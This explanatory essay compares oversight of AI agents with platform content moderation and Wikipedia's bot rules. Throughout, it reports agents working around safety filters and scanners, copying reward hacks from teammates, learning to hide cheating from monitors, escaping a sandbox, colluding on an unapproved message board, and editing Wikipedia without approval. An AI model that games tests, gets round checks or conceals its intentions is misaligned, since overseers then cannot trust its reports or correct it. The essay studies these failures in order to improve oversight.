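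In this case, OpenAI had wanted persistence. The economic condition helps explain why that persistence went wrong, even though an agent earns nothing. Another attempt takes the agent almost no effort, and its training has pushed it towards finishing the task, so it has little reason to stop by itself. A limit on refusals, such as auto mode's limit of three in a row, stops it from outside.

In another incident, a security scanner blocked the same model, which got around it and told the user it was doing so. Spammers, by contrast, try to hide the pattern a filter detects. An agent that announces its workarounds is much easier to correct, although a company's list of known incidents will leave out any that an agent successfully concealed.

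OpenAI concluded that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. This makes it hard to decide how much to tell an agent after a refusal. Auto mode gives a reason, much as Facebook explained its rules to people who sent too many friend requests. The reason can help an agent that misunderstood the task find a safe alternative, but it also gives information about the filter to an agent determined to reach the forbidden result. A sensible compromise would be to explain the first refusal and pause the agent if it keeps pursuing that result.

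Sometimes the operator's own instructions encourage an agent to work around the rules. IT Brief Australia describes an agent that tried several workarounds before it switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its prompt had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote it, after which similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on those models, describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks to complete tasks, so a badly worded prompt at one company can't fully explain this behavior.

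### Agents that copy one another

The changed spellings on Instagram spread because users saw what others were doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in a similar way. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

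The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to bypass tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected.

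| What the agent encountered | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

These figures come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but the jump to 94 percent is large. The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

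In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it. The sentence apparently worked as permission to cheat, even though it read as a neutral description of the procedure.

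Agents also copied cheats that the system had rejected, so permission can't fully explain the copying. The record also gave them working code for a test that every honest solution failed. A platform normally removes a post that breaks its rules, but here the rejected cheats stayed where the next agent could read them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the spread. Experience with content moderation makes this an obvious test, and an operator could run it easily.

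Correcting the record later only partly worked. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it. In another experiment without labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

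The habit also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new session seems to remove most of the effect, but platforms can't do the same with their users.

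Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

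How far the cheat spreads depends heavily on the task, and also on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it. About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. The percentages won't transfer to agents that book hotels or answer customers. But an operator who tests an agent alone and then puts it in a team can't assume it will behave the same way.

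### What retraining removes

Platforms can teach, restrict or ban spammers, but they can't retrain them the way a developer can retrain an agent. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that AI companies should put most of their safety effort into training, and that if a filter has to catch a lot of bad output, something has already gone wrong in training. Forum AI, the author's company, evaluates models for this purpose and so has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still reasonable, because an agent that doesn't try to leave its sandbox is safer than one that tries and fails.

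It is hard to tell which of these the developer has produced. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI paused its model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that could interrupt a session. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only actions that OpenAI judged minor. Zvi objects that this shows better policing of a model still inclined to get around restrictions, and doubts that forgetfulness was ever the real problem. The catch rate can't settle the question. A fall in the number of attempts would be better evidence, provided the developer could count them all.

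Training can make models' cheating harder to detect. According to Vaid's summary, Baker and colleagues used a monitor in 2025 to detect reward hacking by reading models' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in that reasoning. In 2026 Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models could learn to conceal their intentions even when training penalised only their final actions, and that the concealment carried over to new tasks.

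Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden workaround 100 times in 10,000 sessions, and a monitor detects 80 of the attempts. The developer retrains the agent, and the monitor now detects 8.

| Possible result of retraining | Attempts | Share detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| The agent hides its attempts | 100 | 8% | 8 |

The monitor's log looks the same whether the agent has stopped using workarounds or has learned to hide them. Similarly, the restricted tags on Instagram would have had fewer posts whether people had stopped posting or had changed how they spelled the tags. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs evidence that was not used in training, such as results from a second monitor or a direct check of which files the agent changed. If that evidence shows as many workarounds as before, the agent has learned what the first monitor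 looks for.

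## Measuring what oversight misses

A count of what a filter caught is a poor guide to how much got past it. In 2018 YouTube began publishing the number of videos it had removed, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. That number rises when people post more banned material, but also when a filter starts removing harmless posts. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and this would have raised Meta's total removals even if users had kept posting the same things.

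A count can also exaggerate a real change. Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59 percent. Over the same period, Meta (2026) estimated that the fake share of daily users rose from about 4 percent to about 5 percent. If those estimates are rounded to whole numbers, the share could have barely grown, or it could have grown by as much as 57 percent.

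Another popular statistic was the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook it passed 97 percent, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the figure didn't show what the company missed. If software finds 97 posts, users report three and nobody notices another 900, the rate is still 97 percent.

### Sampling what people saw

Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and labeling the content that people saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The estimate therefore includes harmful views whether Meta found the post too late, left it in a queue, wrongly cleared it or never detected it. YouTube added a similar measure, the violative view rate, in 2021.

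According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent of views on Facebook in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026 because of real-world events. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

These figures also depend on how people label the sample. In late 2025 nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its gambling rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A change in labelling could also account for part of the recent fall in nudity on Facebook, since Meta announced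 in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards. Meta could check this by labelling one sample with both methods.

Small labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates prevalence every day with a language model as the labeller. They give the effect of its errors as

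measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the model recognises, and f is its false positive rate. If p is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent and f is 0.1 percent, the measured prevalence is about 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of the apparent violations are harmless. Missing a tenth of the violations distorts the estimate much less, since by itself it would only lower it to 0.09 percent. Pinterest therefore concentrates on avoiding false positives. It can also correct the estimate by solving the equation for p, once people have checked enough labels to estimate r and f.

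Pinterest also samples risky posts more often, because a plain random sample would contain few violations. It then weights each sampled post to correct for this oversampling. Suppose software rates 10,000 of a million views as risky. The platform labels 1,000 of those, or one in 10, and 1,000 of the other 990,000, or one in 990. If it finds 50 violations in the risky group and one in the other, the estimate is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490 violating views, or 0.15 percent. The single violation in the low-risk group accounts for 990 of those views, so the estimate is still quite uncertain.

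Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the case for sampling. But prevalence doesn't account for severity, so a death threat that only its target reads counts as one view, the same as a glimpse of a mildly indecent photo.

Platforms estimate wrongful removals separately. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes sampling posts that the company has acted against and checking how many broke the rules. In the first half of 2026, about 91 percent did on Facebook, so roughly one action in 11 was a mistake. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in a quarter, but with hundreds of billions of posts, 0.1 percent could be 200 million or more.

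### What the EU's database leaves out

The EU collects moderation decisions in a public database. Under Article 24 of the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must send the European Commission the statements of reasons they must give users, with personal data removed. Each entry records the type of content and restriction, the rule applied and whether the platform used software. Researchers can use the entries to compare how much platforms automate, or which rules they enforce most.

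Outsiders can't use the database entries to find missed violations, because an entry exists only if a platform restricted something. A harmful post that nobody noticed leaves no entry, and neither does a report that the platform rejected. Suppose two platforms each carry 1,000 illegal posts, and the first restricts 900 while the second restricts 100. The database would show nine times as many entries for the first platform, and a casual reader might conclude that it had more illegal posts. The entries also omit the posts themselves, so outsiders usually can't check whether a restriction was right.

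Outsiders can measure some of what moderation misses, because many posts are public. For Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers labelled random samples of posts from six platforms, weighted by how many people saw each post. Nobody outside the companies involved can sample AI agents' sessions this way, because the logs are private.

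### Three kinds of evidence about agents

Most evidence about agents' harmful actions comes from sessions that a monitor flagged and tests that researchers staged. Auditing randomly chosen sessions would be the closest equivalent to prevalence sampling in content moderation.

| Evidence | Best use | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | Finding examples of real harm | Omits whatever the monitor missed |
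| Staged tests | Comparing models in the same situation | Researchers decide how often temptation arises |
| Random audits | Estimating how common harm is | Little bias if the sample is complete, but few or no cases of rare harm |

The comparison of auto mode with manual approval from May and June 2026 used only flagged sessions. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 (easily reversed and on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company).

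Differences in flagging alone could produce this gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems caught 63 harmful ones in each. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, a blocked command made them more likely to flag a session. These shares also leave out harm in unflagged sessions. If one in 1,000 of the other 99,000 manual sessions was harmful, the systems missed 99 harmful sessions and caught 63.

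The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic published the number of flagged and total sessions in each mode and graded a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Staged tests avoid the problem of flagging because researchers examine every run. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

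The rates ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

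None of these rates predicts how often an agent will cheat at a particular company. Suppose a model cheats in 40 percent of runs in the shared-storage scenario and never in the other 24. Its average across all 25 is 1.6 percent, but a company that uses it only to clean up shared storage could see a rate closer to 40 percent, while one that never gives agents such work might see no cheating. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use.

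Measuring cheating also requires detecting it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search the institute's test records for cheating. The institute treats its results as lower limits because the model may have missed some cases. It estimated the miss rate from cheating that people had already identified, but this estimate can't account for cheating too subtle for either people or the model to detect. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its software found, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the cheating that the software missed.

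A random audit would draw from all sessions, flagged or not. The operator would first have to decide whether to sample sessions or tool calls. Sampling sessions counts a two-minute question as much as an overnight task, while sampling tool calls gives long tasks more weight. Platforms weight posts by views, but agents' actions have no equally obvious measure of exposure. The operator could sample sessions with access to live systems more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, as Pinterest does with risky posts.

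Even a well-drawn sample can miss harm. If a developer can read only the sessions of customers who share their data, the result may not apply to other customers. A log might also record that an agent cancelled a job but not that the job belonged to a colleague.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor reads n random sessions and finds no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

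(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to a company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day, assuming an auditor needs five minutes per session.

| Clean sessions | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful sessions a day at that limit | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 250 hours |
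| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 25,000 hours |

After reading 3,000 sessions over 250 hours and finding no problems, the auditor still can't rule out 100 serious incidents a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the sample is too small to show that. If the auditor recognises only half of the harmful sessions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions doubles from one in 1,000 to one in 500. If one of the 3,000 sessions is found to be harmful, the limit is about one in 630.

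Comparing two safeguards takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one of them cuts serious harm from one session in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a company would need about 47,000 random sessions with each safeguard. This helps explain the appeal of reading flagged sessions, where reviewers find far more harm per hour.

A language model could read 300,000 sessions, but most of its flags could be false alarms. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the model wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms and at most 30 real ones. People can check that many sessions, but they would still not see the harmful ones the model failed to flag.

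### Harm too rare to sample

Some of the worst incidents are rare and involve many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Suppose each agent's work was one session, among 10 million that month. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would miss all 1,200 about 70 percent of the time. Even if the sample included one, an auditor might not be able to tell from that session alone that it was part of a coordinated attack.

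Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Victims can notice harm that an operator's own checks miss, so an operator needs a way for outsiders to report incidents. A report also gives investigators a starting point for explaining an incident, which a prevalence estimate would only count. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of the independent AI evaluator's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

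Collections of incidents are useful for finding kinds of failure, but not for estimating rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints from public posts. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 (3.4 percent) as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many sessions they were drawn from, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file.

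METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller catalogue of 44 cases, 18 of them from METR's own evaluations. None involved an agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

Once an incident has revealed a danger, researchers can recreate it and measure how often an agent goes wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a login problem and found a powerful key in an unrelated file. Suppose a developer stages that situation 1,000 times and the agent misuses the key in 50 runs, or 5 percent. Suppose the developer also finds from its logs that the situation arises in one of every 20,000 real sessions. If the agent behaves in real work as it did in the test, it would misuse a key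 once in 400,000 sessions, or once every four days at 100,000 sessions a day. To rule out a higher rate by random audit alone, the developer would have to read 1.2 million sessions and find no misuse.

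## Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia bots are programs that edit without a person approving each change. The site has had them since 2002, when one began turning census data into short articles about American towns, and volunteers have since developed a detailed system for supervising them. Anyone can look up what a bot has done, because Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each page and records which account made each change, whereas most AI agents' logs are private.

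### Applying to run a bot

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to get approval for each task before a bot starts it. The operator applies in public, states precisely what the bot will do, and shows that other editors want it done. The operator should also have experience with the kind of work the bot will take over.

The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, then usually allows a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, checks its edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors ask questions. The group can then approve the task, refuse it or extend the trial. It sometimes skips the trial if the task is simple and it trusts the operator.

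One of the largest bot jobs went through this process in two days. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Adam Shoreland applied in February 2013 to have Addbot remove links between language editions that a new central database had made redundant. It was the 32nd task he had proposed for the bot. He also got approval from other language editions and set up a page where anyone could follow the work. In 20 days that March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, without major objections.

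Wikipedia approves a bot for a particular task, and its operator can make some adjustments without applying again. The operator of a bot that archives one project's discussions can change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it, but should apply again before using the bot on another project's page. This kind of approval is much narrower than the allow-rules that let a coding agent run any Python program.

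A short trial catches frequent mistakes but can easily miss rare ones, so Wikipedia also has rules for bots that are already running.

### Running it

A bot edits from its own account, usually with "bot" in the name, and its user page identifies the operator's account. This labeling makes the bot's edits easy to find. But the site's list of recent changes leaves out approved bots' edits by default, so fewer people may come across them.

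Bots are usually limited to 20 edits a minute, and operators need explicit approval to go faster. Addbot's 146,614 reverts averaged about five a minute. At 20 edits a minute, a fault that nobody notices for eight hours could leave 9,600 bad edits to repair. Under the policy, operators should therefore run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits.

Wikipedia generally doesn't allow unsupervised bots to do work that depends on context. This includes correcting spelling, because an apparent mistake may be part of a quotation. The community can make exceptions, and it lets bots remove vandalism if it has accepted their false positive rate.

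The operator has to answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it does. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or does something outside its approval. The approvals group can also reconsider a task it has approved. If neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years, the approval expires after a week's notice.

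Some bots can use administrators' powers, such as deleting pages. Their operators must be administrators, and an administrator who loses those powers for misconduct loses them for the bot as well. An employer could apply the same rule to agents, so that nobody could use an agent to do something they had no right to do themselves.

### When the anti-vandalism bot stopped

ClueBot NG has used machine learning to find and undo vandalism on Wikipedia since 2010. In the first half of 2011, it stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages to measure how much Wikipedia depended on the bot. Without it, Wikipedia took almost twice as long overall to undo edits. Fewer of the edits made during the outages were undone at first, but other editors and tools eventually caught up.

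The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. Readers would have seen more vandalism during an outage, but people could still repair most of the damage later. ClueBot NG was also fairly new, so the people who took over were presumably still in practice. An outage after 15 years of relying on a bot could go worse, because people might have lost their skills by then. Mitchell and colleagues warn of the same loss in people who supervise agents.

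### Whether the bots were fighting

Bots that are approved separately may still work badly together. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with three times for people. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this was probably because operators had no formal way to coordinate.

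Bots also edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits than of people's. The paper acknowledged this and suggested that the conflict had probably ended in 2013, when the central database took over the links between language editions.

Geiger and Halfaker objected that a revert often involves no conflict. For example, editors disagreed about how to punctuate the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. When one editor renamed it, a bot updated an old link so that it still led to the article. Seven months later, another editor restored the earlier name, and a second bot changed the link back. The log records one bot undoing another's work, but both were running the same code to keep the link working.

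They sorted the reverts by reading the notes that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. The table shows the results for articles on English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016.

| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of bot-on-bot reverts |
|---|---|
| Updating links between language editions | 49% |
| Fixing links after an article changed its name | 45% |
| Other routine work | 3% |
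| Taking part in a known conflict | 1.4% |
| Unclear | 1.5% |

Across seven language editions, they estimated that at most 4 percent of reverts, and probably about 0.5 percent, were conflicts. The lower figure counts only cases where the same two bots had more than one revert on a page and each revert came within 180 days. It would miss a faulty bot that wrongly undid thousands of edits once each, so the 4 percent limit is safer. By either figure, most of the reverts that looked like fighting were maintenance.

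The real conflicts came from small oversights. Mathbot wrote links in a long form and FrescoBot shortened them, and the two undid each other's changes to one page for two and a half years before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a fault made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times. When editors complained, CyberBot II's operator quickly switched it off, fixed the fault and explained what happened.

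While CyberBot II was deleting references, it still recorded in its notes that it was rescuing them. An operator who checked only the notes would have thought the bot was working correctly. Anthropic's auto mode classifier avoids a similar problem by judging an agent's tool calls without reading the agent's explanations.

In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. The two researchers were well placed to investigate, because both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it. But a conflict that no editor had noticed would also have been harder for them to recognise.

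### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026 an AI agent called Tom began editing Wikipedia without applying for approval. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, was chief technology officer at Covexent, a financial modelling company. He had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model work autonomously.

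The agent's account, TomWikiAssist, started editing in the first week of March, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent listed three articles it had written: "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that could have passed a casual check.

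Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of AI writing and raised the problem on 6 March. ForkLog credits an editor called SecretSpectre with noticing the account first. When SecretSpectre contacted the agent, it admitted it was an AI. It also put a notice on its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work, although the bot policy makes the operator responsible for that.

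One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. The technique resembled a prompt injection, but the editor used it for defence. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for being an unapproved bot, regardless of the quality of its articles. An editor quoted in the bot policy compares approval to a driving licence, since even a skilled driver can get into trouble for driving without one.

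Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the account's discussion page what the agent had been for. A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page, and the agent replied at length, giving the name of its alleged operator without being asked. The bot policy requires only the operator's account name, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' real names.

An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor searched the agent's code online and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent then accused the editor of incivility and harassment. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it. It then lost access to its discussion page too.

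The agent continued posting on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It called the block fair because it had not applied for approval, but objected to editors' questions about whether it or its owner had decided what to edit. Gizmodo quotes its claim that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but the account started in March and had drawn attention by 6 March.

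According to Gizmodo, the agent also wrote that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it had chosen the articles itself and made changes without human approval. The Wikipedian contacted someone it believed to be the operator but had received no reply by publication. The operator could have influenced the posts, so they are weak evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted.

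The case showed how agents differ from bots. An operator can describe precisely how a bot will fix links, but an agent's task of contributing to interesting articles is too vague for anyone to approve. Speed limits wouldn't have helped either. Editors discussing AI agents at the time pointed out that an agent can work at a person's pace, so it doesn't stand out as older bots do.

The block still worked after the string failed, because Wikipedia enforces blocks itself and doesn't need an operator's cooperation. But it applied only to an account that had admitted it was a bot, and ForkLog quotes Lebleu as saying editors were fortunate that it was so open. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid where it was running. They blocked that account too.

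### A rule about text

English Wikipedia already prohibited editors from using language models to write new articles from scratch. Later in March, it extended the ban to writing or rewriting any article content. Editors can still have a model copy-edit their own writing or translate an article from another language edition. Reports of the vote differ, but Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* gives it as 40 to 2.

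The text rule covers a person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot, while the bot policy covers a program that makes unapproved edits, even if a person wrote every word of them. TomWikiAssist's articles would have broken both rules.

The text rule is harder to enforce, because editors have to recognise AI writing from its style, false references or traces left by a chatbot. Since September 2026, one of Wikipedia's editing tools has warned users who paste text containing such traces. The warning helps people who don't know the rule, much as Facebook's explanations helped users who sent too many friend requests. But someone who wants to evade the rule can remove the traces first.

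### Agents that never registered

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported activity on its sites by agents it believed OpenAI had run. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) describes edits that nobody had disclosed or submitted for approval, including "potentially malicious" edits meant to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

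The known damage was small. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests and that none were on pages general readers see. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems. But it investigated only after reports of agents misusing other sites, and it was concerned by how much effort finding the activity took. It wants AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify.

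Public logs are little use if nobody reads them. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki for two months in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Thousands of agents used the wiki as a message board to share answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but nobody disclosed this until the researchers' report months later. OpenAI disputed that this was hacking. The wiki had been abandoned, so it had no volunteers like those who spotted TomWikiAssist within days.

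### What other operators can copy

Registration should be easier for a company to enforce on its own systems than for Wikipedia, which lets almost anyone edit. The company can refuse to issue a password or key to an agent until someone has described its task and agreed to answer for it. A limited trial would also help, but the company would need to repeat it more often than Wikipedia does, because an agent may behave differently after its developer updates the model, while a bot that fixes links runs the same code until its operator changes it.

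Wikipedia also shows why editors need to be able to reach the person responsible for a bot. CyberBot II's operator could switch it off and repair the code. Editors dealing with TomWikiAssist had to question the agent instead, and its operator appears to have disabled the one control that had stopped it.

The rest of the system is harder to copy. Wikipedia can let bots edit without checking each change because strangers can inspect the edits and anyone can easily restore an earlier version. A company's private log has far fewer readers, and many of its agents' actions have no earlier version to restore. AnomieBOT could repair each of CyberBot II's mistakes by putting the missing text back. If CyberBot II had been sending refunds to the wrong customers, a second bot could have found every mistake without being able to recover the money.

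## Who runs the oversight and whom it serves

Wikipedia's volunteers write and enforce the rules for bots, and they earn nothing from the bots' work. On a commercial platform, the company that profits from people's posts also decides which ones to remove. Tarleton Gillespie, an American media scholar, argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is central to what platforms offer, although they prefer to present themselves as neutral hosts. If he is right, moderation decisions are also product decisions, and it matters who in the company makes them.

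### Reviewers without authority

The people who read disputed posts often work for a different company from the one that wrote the rules. Platforms often hire contractors in lower-wage countries, according to *Content Moderation Futures*. Meta has used large firms such as Accenture. It has also used Sama in Kenya, which critics have called a sweatshop, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

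Contractors can quickly supply more languages and cover the night shift. But outsourcing separates the people who see a rule fail from the people who can change it. If a platform judges its contractors by how closely they follow the rules, a reviewer who thinks a rule is absurd gains little by objecting. Companies also make staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which is partly why researchers have rarely heard about the work from the people who do it.

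### Safety teams and growth

Employees who write and manage the rules have more authority than contractors, but they compete with the rest of the business for money and attention. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) describes their teams as "routinely embattled and under-resourced." The 33 practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* also complained of underinvestment. People in most professions would like a larger budget, so a company's decisions are better evidence than these complaints.

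One such decision concerned advertising fraud. According to *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, internal documents showed that Meta's software blocked an ad only when it was 95 percent certain of fraud. Scam and illegal ads brought in up to 10 percent of Meta's annual revenue. If p is the probability of fraud, blocking an ad does more good than harm when

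p × harm from a fraudulent ad > (1 − p) × harm from blocking an honest one

A threshold of 95 percent makes sense if blocking one honest ad is as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones run. A fraud victim might object to that ratio more than an honest advertiser would, but only the advertiser pays Meta. The threshold is only part of what Meta does about fraud, and the company says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025.

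A new owner can change a platform's priorities. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he halved its workforce and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. *Content Moderation Futures* cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the following weeks.

Governments can also change what users see without changing the platform's own rules. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted about 84.6 million items because they broke local laws, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). More than 84 million of them were gambling posts in Indonesia.

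In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that regulators should look at how a company organises moderation instead of concentrating on individual posts. One of Douek's proposals is to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. The enforcement staff would then have less reason to spare a politician whose goodwill the company needs.

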